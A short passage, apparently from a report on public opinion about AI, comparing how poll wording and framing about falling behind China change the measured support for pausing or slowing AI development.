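The wording of a poll can change how much support a pause appears to have by a lot. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe, about twice the share who chose to stop in the Quinnipiac poll. Both results can be right, since someone who would rather slow down may still say yes to a pause when the survey doesn't offer slowing down as an option.

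Telling respondents that caution could mean falling behind China has a similar effect. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not present falling behind as a possible result of caution. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll that did. In that poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.
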